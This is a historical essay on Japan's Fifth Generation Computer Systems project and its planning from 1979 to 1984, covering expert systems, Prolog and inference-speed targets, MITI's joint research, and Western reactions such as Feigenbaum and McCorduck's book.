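# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project, Its American and British Rivals, and Today's Plans for AGI

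## Expert systems, logic programming and Japanese industrial policy around 1980

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese national research programme that began in 1982 and ran for a little over ten years. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) proposed and funded it, and a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried it out. The aim was to build a computer that could store knowledge, reason over it and converse with people in ordinary language. In 1983 the United States responded with Strategic Computing, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and Britain responded with the Alvey Programme. All three missed their main goals. They are an earlier case of institutions planning for machine intelligence on a timetable, as governments and companies are now doing for artificial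 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

The Japanese plan combined two lines of research, expert systems and logic programming, with a long-standing practice of getting rival Japanese companies to do research together.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written as if-then rules, to particular cases. The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives Rule 36 in full. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is bacteroides, a kind of gut bacterium.

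Suppose a laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's blood and the doctor has typed in the results. MYCIN stores each fact as an object, an attribute and a value: organism 1, stain, negative; organism 1, shape, rod; organism 1, oxygen, anaerobic. These facts meet all three conditions of the rule, so the program adds a new fact, that the identity of organism 1 is bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6. Certainties run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the oxygen, the program takes the lowest figure as the certainty of the whole premise and lowers the certainty of its conclusion accordingly. Other rules may support different identities. In one case that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN gave an organism a certainty of 0.74 of being E. coli and 0.7 of being bacteroides, and listed several weaker candidates.

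The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects every rule whose conclusion names an identity and checks the rules' conditions. If a condition is still unknown, establishing it becomes a new goal, and the program looks for further rules to settle it. It asks the doctor only when the rules cannot supply the fact, and if the doctor cannot supply it either, it drops the rule that depends on it. A consultation took 50 or 60 questions and ended with a recommended drug and dose.

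*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* stresses that an expert system has two separate parts, a knowledge base that holds the rules and an inference engine that applies them. This separation lets an expert add or correct one rule without rewriting the program, and a doctor who asks why the program has posed a question can see the rule that prompted it. MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, and each normally needed a medical specialist to state it and a programmer to translate it. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum named this work knowledge engineering. Van Melle concedes that the simple rule format sometimes fitted badly with the way doctors actually decide, and that experts new to the system often stumbled over its backward reasoning.

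Feigenbaum had drawn a general lesson from DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of unknown chemical compounds. DENDRAL did well more because it contained a great deal of chemistry than because of its general problem-solving methods. If the same held for other subjects, progress in AI would come from storing more knowledge and searching it faster, and a government could plan for both.

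### The standing of AI in 1980

AI had a poor reputation with its funders. Gaines recalls in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that AI's promoters oversold it in the 1960s and that a backlash followed in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and the council cut its support for most university groups. In the United States, DARPA had paid for much of the early work, but during the 1970s it shifted money from open-ended AI research to projects with a definite military use.

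The Japanese planners knew about the disappointments. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, ran the planning study. Its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) notes that researchers had once thought machine translation was within easy reach, and that work on it declined when it proved too difficult. Programs for everyday language still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects.

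Expert systems were a recent and hopeful exception. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), a Stanford report, cites CRYSALIS, EXPERT and VM, which come from science and medicine, and R1, which had the clearest commercial use. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, began using R1 around 1980 to check that customers' orders for its VAX computers included all the parts they needed. MYCIN stayed a research program. A planner in 1980 therefore had little commercial evidence to go on, perhaps one well-known system in daily use at one company, and the rule bases were small. One of the 1981 Japanese targets was a question-answering system with 10,000 rules or more, about twenty times as many as MYCIN had.

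### Logic programming

MYCIN's developers wrote it in LISP, the usual language of American AI research, and had to program the reasoning procedure themselves. Logic programming languages have such a procedure built in. The programmer writes statements that serve as axioms, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them.

Logic programming came out of research on proving theorems by machine. According to *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, its foundation was Alan Robinson's 1965 paper on automated deduction, and in 1974 Robert Kowalski showed how a restricted form of Robinson's method could run programs. Meanwhile, Alain Colmerauer in France wanted a computer to converse in human language, and he and his colleagues produced Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first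 version of Prolog to 1972.

Here is a complete Prolog program of four lines:

```
parent(haru, emi).
parent(haru, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts: Haru is a parent of Emi, and so on. The last is a rule. Capital letters mark variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and", so the line reads: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. Now ask for Haru's grandchild with the query `grandparent(haru, Who)`. Prolog tries clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right:

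1. The query matches the rule, with X as Haru. There are now two things to prove: that Haru is a parent of some Y, and that this Y is a parent of Who.
2. The first of these matches the fact about Emi, so Y is Emi. Prolog looks for a child of Emi, compares the goal with all three parent facts and finds none that fits.
3. It goes back to its last choice, an operation called backtracking, and takes the next fact. Now Y is Ken.
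4. It looks for a child of Ken, and the third fact fits. Who is Yuki, and the proof is complete.

Each successful match of a goal with a fact or a rule is one logical inference, as defined in *Logical Inferences Per Second*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington. This query took four inferences. Five other comparisons failed and do not count. The finished proof uses only three of the four inferences, because the step through Emi did not lead to a solution.

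The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), the number of such steps a machine completes each second. A machine that completed the query's four steps in a thousandth of a second would be working at 4,000 LIPS.

Four inferences are too few to time, so Prolog's implementers settled on a standard test, which the manual of ECLiPSe (2023), a logic programming system still in use, prints in full. The program reverses a list of 30 items in a deliberately inefficient way. It removes the first item, reverses the rest, then goes through the whole reversed list to add the first item at the end. Reversing takes 31 steps, one for each length from 30 down to 0. Adding an item to the end of a list of length k takes k + 1 steps, which sums to 465 for k from 0 to 29, so the total is 496 inferences. According to the manual, the test measures the speed of list handling and little else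 about a system.

People noticed early that logical inferences per second (LIPS) was an imprecise measure of computer speed. McKay's *More on LIPS and Benchmarking Problems* (1983) reported claims of 20,000 to 40,000 LIPS for the fastest systems, compiled Prolog on the DEC-10 and DEC-20 mainframes, but pointed out that the figure depended on the test program and on what one chose to count. A 1983 ICOT paper by Nishikawa put compiled Prolog on a DEC-2060 at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, while JIPDEC's rougher estimate for machines of the day was 10,000 to 100,000. LIPS is therefore adequate for comparing machines that differ by a factor of a hundred but poor for comparing those that differ by a factor of two. It also does not measure whether the inferences are useful.

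### One instruction at a time

Nearly all computers in 1980 fetched one instruction, carried it out and went on to the next. JIPDEC's planners thought this design dated from a time when hardware was expensive. Engineers then built as few circuits as possible and kept them busy, and they chose circuits for arithmetic because that was what customers wanted.

Such a machine is poorly suited to inference. For each logical inference, it must find a candidate clause, compare it with the goal piece by piece, fill in the variables and keep a record so that it can backtrack. JIPDEC estimated that this took 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. The planners' benchmark for a general-purpose computer was 4 million instructions a second, which works out to 4,000 to 40,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), roughly what Prolog users were getting. The 1981 target was at least 100 million LIPS. Even at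 100 instructions per inference, that would require 10 billion instructions a second, the combined speed of 2,500 such computers.

Faster components could close only part of the gap, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The other route was parallel processing, in which many processors work together on one problem. Very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs ever more transistors onto one chip, made this look affordable. JIPDEC expected the 100,000 logic gates of a large processor to fit on a single chip within a few years, and a factory that can make one such chip can make thousands.

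Logic programs also seemed easy to run in parallel. In the family-tree query, one processor could have looked for Emi's children while another looked for Ken's, and the dead end would not have delayed the answer. The two conditions of the rule are harder to run in parallel because they share the variable Y. The processor working on the second condition has little to do until the other has found a value for Y, and the two must communicate. The project's later concurrent languages had to handle this problem.

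JIPDEC's report acknowledged that faster devices improve performance almost directly and that systems using them are much easier to build than parallel ones. The planners still left the most promising devices, such as superconducting Josephson junctions, out of the programme because they would not be ready in time.

JIPDEC gave three reasons why AI had not got beyond basic research: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers were too slow at inference for large experiments, and preparing the knowledge and data took too much labour. The plan included work on acquiring knowledge, but JIPDEC judged lack of computing power the most damaging problem, which made a new kind of computer look like the answer. A reader of the MYCIN papers might well have picked the labour instead, since 500 rules run quickly on any machine and the hard part was getting the rules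 from doctors.

### Why "fifth generation"

Engineers and salesmen had sorted computers into generations since the 1960s, mostly by their parts: first vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and, less clearly, chips with very many transistors. Gaines reproduces a version of this scheme that the analyst Withington published in 1974, when the fourth generation was just arriving and the fifth was a forecast.

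| Generation | Years | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1953–58 | Vacuum tubes and delay lines | None |
| 2 | 1958–66 | Transistors and magnetic cores | Compilers, input/output control |
| 3 | 1966–74 | Large-scale integrated circuits, interactive terminals | Operating systems, communications |
| 4 | 1974–82 | Very large file stores, satellite computers | Virtual machines |
| 5 | from 1982 | Magnetic-bubble and laser-holographic devices, distributed systems | Interactive languages, convenient simulation |

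Withington's starting date for the fifth generation matches the year the Japanese project began, but his description of it has no AI and includes magnetic-bubble memory, which soon lost out to ordinary semiconductors. The numbering of generations was already questionable. Gaines argues that the early generations were largely IBM's, since IBM marked them by launching new families of machines, and that after the third it made its computers faster and cheaper without changing the basic design. He cites another writer's complaint that, going strictly by technology, the most powerful computers of 1979–80 would belong to the second and third generations and a hobbyist's machine to the fifth. The Japanese planners took the next number in the series but defined the generation by what the computer could do rather than by the parts inside it.

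### MITI and its joint projects

MITI, the ministry responsible for Japan's industrial growth, regularly organized joint research. It would choose a technology in which Japanese companies lagged, provide money for several years, and bring in firms that otherwise competed. The companies did most of the work in their own laboratories, sometimes with a government laboratory combining their work, and each firm then made and sold its own products.

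The project that did most for MITI's reputation was on VLSI chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked on it together under the ministry between 1976 and 1980. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, counts it among the projects that improved the firms' skills, in this case in chip design and fabrication. Conditions were favourable because everyone knew what a better chip was (more transistors, fewer defects), all five companies needed the same manufacturing methods, and they could share those methods and still compete on products.

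MITI's efforts in software went much worse. The first was the Japan Software Company, a joint venture of Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and a bank, which ran from 1966 to 1972 with 200 engineers and a subsidy of 2 billion yen. It was meant to develop a common language for writing basic software that would run on the three makers' incompatible machines. The technical knowledge for this hardly existed, and the partners stopped needing the language when Hitachi and Fujitsu decided to make their computers compatible with IBM's. The company never produced the language, and MITI dissolved it.

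A later project failed because its teams stuck to their original plan. In 1976 seventeen firms set out to build an automated "software factory", with 7.5 billion yen over five years. They chose to write tools for PL/I, a programming language that never became widely used, and for batch processing, in which a programmer submits a job and waits for the result. By the end of the 1970s programmers were moving to interactive terminals, but the teams kept to their early decisions. The project produced about 20 tools, some of which individual companies used. Cusumano blames this and similar failures on poor planning, disagreement about aims, and the difficulty of setting goals while the technology and the market were still changing.

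The Pattern Information Processing System project, the closest forerunner of the Fifth Generation project, did better. It ran from 1971 to 1980 with about 22 billion yen and concentrated on getting computers to recognise printed and written Japanese characters. The main computer manufacturers built subsystems, and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory combined them. Toshiba and Fujitsu later sold products that drew on the work, including machines that read addresses for the post office. The Fifth Generation project inherited some of the image-processing technology and the experience of running the earlier project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the Electrotechnical Laboratory's information sciences division, chaired the planning study's sub-committee on basic theory and later became the director of ICOT.

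## How Japan's planners settled on an intelligent computer, 1979 to 1982

In the mid-1970s MITI asked JIPDEC to investigate a computer that would depart sharply from existing theory and technology, according to Yuji Yamadori, JIPDEC's director for research and international affairs. Yamadori gave this account as the project was ending, and *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprinted it with a longer history by Koichi Furukawa, who had helped to plan the project. MITI's request seems to have left open what kind of computer this would be, but by the end of 1980 JIPDEC's committee had settled on a machine that would reason.

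### The committee

JIPDEC set up the committee in 1979 for what it expected to be a two-year study. The committee spent a third year on the project's schedule and organization, and JIPDEC published the final research and development plan, *第5世代のコンピュータ 研究開発計画*, in March 1982. Profits from bicycle races, which reached JIPDEC through a fund for the machine industry, paid for part of the work. Furukawa recalled well over a hundred meetings and about as many participants.

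Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the main committee of 22. It included six professors, managers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki, a banker and a shipbuilder. There were three subcommittees. Kazuhiro Fuchi led the one on basic theory, Hideo Aiso of Keio University led the one on computer architecture, and Hajime Karatsu, an executive at Matsushita Communication Industrial, led the one on turning the technology into usable systems. Another group studied social conditions. JIPDEC's chart of the committees shows MITI's electronics policy division as the organizer.

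The membership lists for 1980 suggest that researchers from universities and laboratories had the most influence over the choice of theory. Engineers from the computer makers sat on Aiso's architecture subcommittee, but Fuchi's subcommittee had none. Its members came from universities, the Electrotechnical Laboratory and a research laboratory of NTT, the public telephone corporation. A smaller task group of ten, which Moto-oka also headed, had five members from the Electrotechnical Laboratory and none from the six computer makers. On paper, at least, the companies that would have to build the machines had little part in deciding what the machines were for.

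### Five candidate technologies

Furukawa listed five technologies that the committee considered:

- inference computers for processing knowledge
- computers for large databases and knowledge bases
- high-performance workstations
- systems that divide work among specialised computers
- supercomputers for scientific calculation

The committee judged them on whether Japan could make an original contribution to the world, how important the technology would become, whether it met social needs, and whether it fitted government policy for national projects. Originality probably favoured the inference computer, because American companies already sold supercomputers but nobody sold a computer built for logical inference. Furukawa also recalled that officials were then discussing a new role for national projects. Japanese computers had caught up with the best foreign ones, and the next project was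 to produce new technology at Japan's own risk.

The committee decided on the project's objectives by the end of 1980. It made inference central and kept most of the other candidates as supporting parts. JIPDEC's preliminary report of 1981 lists 26 research themes, among them a database machine and a machine for high-speed numerical calculation. Personal workstations became tools for the researchers. Supercomputing also got its own national project. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, in the American computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, mentions it along with a robotics project.

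The preliminary design had three main parts. An inference machine would replace an ordinary computer's central processor, a knowledge-base machine would replace its memory and files, and an "intelligent interface" machine would replace its input and output equipment.

Suppose a clerk asks such a computer aloud, "Can we still ship it on Friday?" JIPDEC's description of an application system implies roughly the following steps:

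1. The interface turns the sound into a sentence and the sentence into a tree that shows its grammatical structure.
2. It uses the earlier conversation to work out what "it" refers to. The result is a description of the problem, usually with gaps.
3. The problem-solving part fills the gaps from its knowledge of the subject, such as how long packing takes and when the lorry leaves.
4. It infers an answer, and it may store something new that it has learned on the way.
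5. It removes whatever the clerk plainly knows already, and the interface turns the rest into speech.

Each step needs a store of knowledge about language, any pictures, shipping, and the machine itself. In 1981 the committee was still considering six hardware designs. Of these, it preferred an improved conventional computer for small machines and data flow for large ones. In a data flow design, an operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive instead of waiting for its turn in a sequence. The committee thought this suited inference because a logical search has many operations that can run at once.

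### The targets in numbers

Furukawa's summary of the committee's proposals describes a prototype with a thousand processors and a combined speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least a thousand times the 100,000 LIPS that JIPDEC credited to the best machines of 1981. Each processor would have to run at 100,000 to 1 million LIPS, matching or beating those machines, and the thousand together would have to lose almost no speed to waiting and communication.

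The preliminary report also set targets for the rest of the system:

| Part of the system | Target in JIPDEC's preliminary report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Retrieval within several seconds; a database machine holding up to 100 to 1,000 gigabytes |
| Machine translation | Several languages, 100,000 words, 90 per cent accuracy, total cost at most 30 per cent of human translation |
| Question answering | Several professional fields, at least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules |
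| Voice typewriter | 10,000 words, with correction of the speaker's errors |
| Spoken conversation | 10,000 words, with natural replies |
| Speaker identification | A few hundred people or more, in a practical time |
| Pictures | About 100,000 stored items |

The translation figures that popular accounts repeated are therefore genuine, but they are more modest than they sound, because human editors were to deal with the remaining 10 per cent. JIPDEC did not specify whether accuracy meant correct words or correct sentences, which makes a large difference to the editors' work. If one word in ten is wrong, a 20-word sentence contains two errors on average and an editor must check every line, whereas if one sentence in ten is wrong, most of the text needs no change.

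Popular accounts also credited the project with a target of 95 per cent accuracy for continuous speech, but JIPDEC's table of targets has no accuracy figure for speech. The number may come from a more detailed part of the planning, though unlike the translation figure, it is not a headline target. Foreign readers could easily have confused detailed targets with headline ones, because the English summary that JIPDEC (1982) published after the conference omits all the performance figures, including the LIPS target.

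JIPDEC stated the speed target and the application targets together, without deriving one from the other. A machine running at 100 million LIPS could apply each of 10,000 rules 10,000 times a second. A hard problem might still use up all that speed, because the number of possible combinations of rules grows much faster than the number of rules. The planners could not tell whether 100 million LIPS was enough for good translation, or far more than it needed, without knowing how a good translation program worked, and nobody had written one.

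### Official promises and comparisons with people

Some official documents in the published plan came close to giving a date for a machine equal to a human being, but none did. In the preliminary report, a committee under MITI's direction described systems whose intelligence would improve greatly "to approach that of a human being". It called for computers with abilities to learn, associate and infer "just like ours". In the chapter on effects, the committee wrote that the 1990s would probably bring robots with senses and "high intelligence approaching those of human beings", which would work in farming, fishing, nursing and transport.

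The committee never defined "approaching" and proposed no test for it. The chapter on targets lists vocabulary sizes, retrieval times and error rates instead of comparing machines with people. A system that met every target in the table would still have needed an editor for its translations and would have answered questions only in fields for which somebody had written rules. The plan also includes more ambitious aims, such as writing programs from a description in ordinary language, but sets no numerical targets for them.

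Much of what the committee imagined concerned society. It thought computers might turn farming and fishing into industries efficient enough to make Japan self-sufficient in food. It expected automatic translation to reduce trouble between nations, and new machines to relieve the energy shortage. It also wanted safeguards against a "runaway computer", and it urged the industry to make sure that rulers could not use computers to govern people and that computers did not turn against mankind.

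At the October 1981 conference, Okamatsu, MITI's director of electronics policy, described the project in narrower terms. He said that it aimed to produce a prototype in ten years and that the government would support only basic research and development. He added that anyone who had come for a clear answer about what a fifth-generation computer was might have been slightly disappointed, since the project existed to explore possibilities.

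JIPDEC wrote of fifth-generation systems in wide use during the 1990s, but its research plan aimed to complete prototypes in 1990. That left a few years to get from laboratory prototypes to wide use, and the committee put no one in charge of that work. Toda, who managed research on data communication at an NTT laboratory, warned the conference that commercializing the results would take more than ten times the effort of the basic research.

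### The evidence the planners used

The planners' best evidence was the number of transistors on a chip, which had risen steadily for years. They extrapolated from that record, and the trend continued. Furukawa wrote in 1993 that memory capacity and the number of logic gates on a chip had roughly quadrupled every three years, which is about a hundredfold increase over ten years. That growth made a thousand processors affordable, or nearly so, but it was not evidence that they could share a problem efficiently, or evidence about intelligence. JIPDEC acknowledged some limits even on the hardware side, such as the area that wiring takes up on a chip and the difficulty of designing large irregular circuits without mistakes.

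Only the evidence from expert systems came from measuring what machines could do, but R1 and MYCIN each covered one narrow task. The planners had to extrapolate from them to far larger rule bases and to knowledge of everyday language, without a series of past results to go on. JIPDEC wrote that understanding natural language and structuring knowledge were nearly within grasp, but gave no test results for either. At the conference, an audience member from Digital Equipment, which used R1, suggested that the project build a fairly large number of expert systems very soon to find out which difficulties mattered. Edward Feigenbaum, an American expert-systems researcher who lectured at the conference, had given similar advice.

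The argument for logic programming was about the form of the language. A problem stated in Prolog is already close to a program, and JIPDEC expected this to narrow the gap between people and machines until computers could work from ordinary speech. That was a reasonable ground for a research project, but it was evidence that a machine would behave intelligently only if proving a statement is like thinking, and nobody had tested that analogy on a large scale. Furukawa himself wrote that there had been no systematic research based on Prolog before the project began. The expectation that logic programs would run easily in parallel was also a claim about logic in general, and Furukawa later called Prolog's lack of any way to run steps concurrently a serious problem.

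JIPDEC wrote more about social need than anything else, and the preliminary report opens with it. Japan produced only about 15 per cent of its energy and 0.3 per cent of its oil. People aged 65 or over were projected to make up 12 per cent of the population in 1990, with higher medical costs and relatively fewer workers to pay them. Productivity had risen in factories but hardly at all in farming, distribution and public services. None of this had any bearing on what a computer could do. Need can justify spending money on a project but does not make it more likely to succeed, and the committee did not separate need from feasibility when it summarised its case for a ten-year timetable. Considering the relationship between needs and "seeds" (its word for new technologies), the committee thought it "quite natural to hope" that a great advance in computers would appear in about ten years.

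Outsiders seem to have cited MITI's earlier projects as grounds for confidence more than the planners did. Popular accounts pointed to the pattern-recognition project of the 1970s as a sign that the ministry could carry out long research programmes. At the conference, Okamatsu said that government policy in information technology had been to catch up by developing things after foreign companies had announced them. He described the new project as a complete departure from that policy and the first of its kind for MITI and for Japan. JIPDEC likewise treated it as an experiment in how to organise original research. The success of the VLSI project is therefore weak evidence about the new project's prospects, since the companies in the VLSI project knew what a better chip looked like.

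None of the five kinds of evidence tracked over time how well machines reasoned, translated or conversed. The planners had a measured trend for chips and a rough estimate of current speed in LIPS, but they assumed the link from speed to intelligence. A sceptic in 1981 could not have used this evidence to refute the plan either.

### Doubts at the conference of October 1981

JIPDEC presented the plan to Japanese and foreign specialists in Tokyo on 19–22 October 1981. The trade minister spoke at the opening, Moto-oka gave the keynote, and Fuchi then spoke on knowledge information processing, the planners' name for the new kind of computing. Researchers from Fuchi's laboratory gave all four Japanese papers on the plan for knowledge processing, including one on logic programming and a personal computer designed for it.

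JIPDEC's English summary of the study contains no minority opinion and does not name any committee member who opposed the choice. The sharpest Japanese criticism on record came from Toda, who was not on the committee, though two people from his laboratory belonged to its working bodies. He praised the project but questioned its central idea. He thought the main objective might be a general-purpose inference mechanism, and he had found it extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the start in a field without enough accumulated experience. He preferred to develop systems for particular applications first, keeping the eventual universal machine in mind, and to let its framework emerge from them.

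Toda's advice agreed with the American advice to build expert systems early, and following it would have changed the order of the work. The project planned to build the general machine and its software first and to rely on applications to show their value. By his reasoning, the designers would learn what the machine had to do only after they had fixed most of its design. But if JIPDEC was right that slow computers were holding AI back, the applications Toda wanted first would stay small until somebody built the machine.

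Japanese manufacturers also had reservations. Schorr, from IBM's research division, said manufacturers tended to be more conservative than researchers and mentioned comments people from Hitachi and Fujitsu had made during the conference. Schorr himself welcomed the project as high-risk basic research in which some things would fail.

The foreign members of the final panel mostly praised the planners for their openness, but several had specific doubts. Szyperski, who headed a West German computing research centre, said the design assumptions had not fully convinced him, and called the name "fifth generation" a very good marketing idea. Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, thought the planners had not consulted users enough. Riganati, of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested that the planners publish a formal list of what the project was not, with detailed reasons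 for their choices, so that others could criticise them in writing. He also pointed out that nobody could judge whether the project was too broad or too narrow without knowing its resources.

Read directed a research organization owned by British banks. In his experience, much of the benefit of a new computer system, sometimes 90 per cent, came from organizing an organization's data and procedures beforehand. He expected the same of expert systems, and he warned that unless the project started organizing knowledge early, it might end up with the tools and nothing to use them on.

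In his closing remarks, Moto-oka acknowledged that the main criticism was the neglect of applications. He said limited resources kept the planners from broadening the project, and that finding a compromise would be a major question from then on. He compared the project to a space shuttle for the world of knowledge, a vehicle on which people from many countries could run experiments. The comparison fits a general-purpose research machine well, but it fits less well with the social promises, which depended on particular applications working.

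### Three stages and a yearly budget

The plan divided ten years into three stages:

- **Initial stage, three years from 1982:** basic technology.
- **Intermediate stage, four years:** small and medium-sized subsystems, such as parts of the inference machine and the knowledge base.
- **Final stage, three years:** a complete prototype.

According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it would make the detailed plan for each stage of the ten-year project at the end of the one before, so that the plan could take account of the results. JIPDEC's 1981 diagram shows a first specification, a trial system, a second specification and finally the prototype. The committee also intended to compare progress with developments elsewhere. If superconducting devices became practical midway, for example, the project could adopt them.

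This was a sensible way to manage research whose results nobody could predict, and it improved on the rigid software-factory project of 1976. Toda said managers would need to support many alternatives in parallel at first, and later choose a few and put most of the effort into those.

Some choices underlay all the stages, however. In Furukawa's description of the basic concept, a logic programming language would form the boundary between hardware and software. The hardware would exist to run the language, and all the software would use it. ICOT's short statement *Aim of the Project* also proposed that logical inference from knowledge bases would be the central function of future computers and that logic programming would supply the language. Reviewers at the end of a stage could change the processor design, the number of machines or even the particular logic language. They were much less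 likely to conclude that logic was the wrong foundation, since the hardware and software groups would then have had no common basis for their work.

The government had not guaranteed funding for ten years. For fiscal 1981 it provided 15 million yen for studies of which technologies the state should support, how to schedule the work and what kind of organization should do it. MITI then asked for 500 million yen for the first project year and planned for about 10 billion yen over the first three. Okamatsu told the conference that these were only MITI's own figures. The Ministry of Finance had been trying for three years to control public spending, and MITI was in "a heated debate with the finance people day after day".

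When Moto-oka and Fuchi presented a ten-year programme to their foreign guests, the Ministry of Finance had not yet agreed to pay for its first year. Bargaining over the budget continued every year after that. The initial stage cost about 8 billion yen and the whole project about 54 billion, a total that *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) also gives. ICOT's managers expected the size of each budget to depend on achievements, which probably gave them a reason to show visible results regularly, even in a stage meant for basic research.

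MITI based its case to the finance officials on risk. Okamatsu argued that the state should step in where a project could have very large effects across the economy but needed a long time, a lot of money and a tolerance for failure that companies lacked. The government accepted enough of this argument to go ahead, and in 1982 it set up ICOT, a separate body in which private companies invested jointly with the state. According to Ishikawa, the project would employ around 100 young engineers.

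## How the Japanese plan alarmed the West, 1981 to 1984

JIPDEC's plan set 1990 as the date for prototypes and gave no date for a machine equal to a human. By the summer of 1983, American reviewers were describing the project as a ten-year race to build machines that could reason. They took this description mostly from one American book. Specialists in logic programming, who had written about the project earlier, saw it mainly as a bold bet on their field.

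### Early reports from logic programmers

By 1982 David Warren was working at SRI International, a research institute in California. His Prolog compiler for the DEC-10 mainframe was the usual standard for judging speed. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982), written about a year after the Tokyo conference, gave his personal view of the project, its significance and people's reactions to it. He described the announced plan as a national project to develop highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s.

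Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, was clearly pleased. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (1982), he credited the Japanese with seeing that logic programming could contribute to databases and software specification as well as AI, and that it suited machines with many processors.

Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who was developing a parallel relative of Prolog, visited ICOT in 1982 and published a trip report the next year. Shapiro (1992) quotes its main points. He thought the Japanese had two goals. They wanted to build integrated hardware and software systems for the main computer applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's standing by doing original research and sharing the results, which would answer the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge. In 1982 he expected success to depend more on the leaders' coherent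 vision and the enthusiasm they generated than on money or staff numbers.

Shapiro recalled that the project's supporters expected its ten years to prove logic programming superior beyond doubt and to put commercial applications well on their way. Their forecast was about a programming method, and the project had just endorsed their own work.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's argument

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford expert-systems researcher who had lectured at the Tokyo conference, wrote *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983) with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They started from the lesson Feigenbaum had drawn from DENDRAL, that a program performs well mainly because it contains a lot of knowledge. In his New York Times review, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) quoted their view that intelligence depends less on the power to reason than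 on a "messy bunch of details, facts, rules of good guessing" and experience.

They reasoned that if knowledge makes programs useful, then machines that store and apply it can make knowledge a source of wealth, as land, labour and capital had been. They expected computers to take over from people the work of producing the world's future knowledge, and they thought the first country to have such machines would have an advantage in every industry.

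Feigenbaum explained Japan's commercial motive in a television interview in late 1983, summarized in *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*. He said Japanese companies had a small share of the world computer market, and IBM's dominance made it hard to gain more. They could do better in a field IBM had neglected if they captured a large part of it before IBM reacted. According to Lehmann-Haupt, he and McCorduck added in the book that even a partial Japanese success would probably make it pointless for any other nation to compete, and that the United States would become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society".

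This made the argument hard to answer on technical grounds. A reader could doubt that computers would understand ordinary speech by 1990 and still accept that America had to act. The weaker assumption was that whoever fell behind would stay behind. The authors' own account of Japan counted against it. They argued that every great industrial nation goes through a phase of imitation, and Japan had come from behind to lead in cars and consumer electronics. They gave no clear reason why knowledge-processing computers would be different, at least none that their reviewers reported.

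The book put the American lead at two or three years and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*. Taken literally, this meant the lead would run out around 1986, when ICOT planned to be in the middle of its second stage and still several years from a complete machine.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed five options for the United States:

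- do nothing and muddle through
- form industrial consortia
- enter a joint venture with the Japanese
- concentrate on software, America's strong point
- set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology

They strongly favoured the laboratory, which would gather, combine and distribute all knowledge, improving cost, speed and volume many times over. They did not doubt the ability of American researchers, but thought the obstacle was American dislike of group projects and of government involvement in business.

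Reviewers made the schedule sound firmer. Lehmann-Haupt gave the speed target correctly but described it as part of a Japanese commitment to produce the new computers within a decade. The Monitor's reviewer wrote that 40 researchers would introduce machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years if all went to schedule. The publisher's jacket copy promised machines that could reason, make judgments and understand speech. A reader of these accounts would not have known that MITI had promised only a prototype, or that the planners meant to revise their plan after each stage.

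### The evidence in the book

The best evidence was the record of expert systems. In the television interview, Feigenbaum described a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh that covered about 500 diseases and 3,500 signs and symptoms, and he demonstrated a program that helped the French oil company Elf Aquitaine decide where to drill. Even a reviewer who disliked the alarm agreed that companies had begun to pay for such results. But each program, like MYCIN, covered a single field. These programs did not show that a machine could gather all knowledge, or that a country's wealth would come to depend on such a machine.

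Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers, and he and McCorduck reported that Kazuhiro Fuchi had hired only young people for ICOT, against Japanese custom, and seemed to be on a personal campaign to end the stereotype of the Japanese as uncreative. This was good evidence of determination. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck conceded that the Japanese had little experience in software innovation and knowledge engineering, which were the most important skills according to the two writers' own theory.

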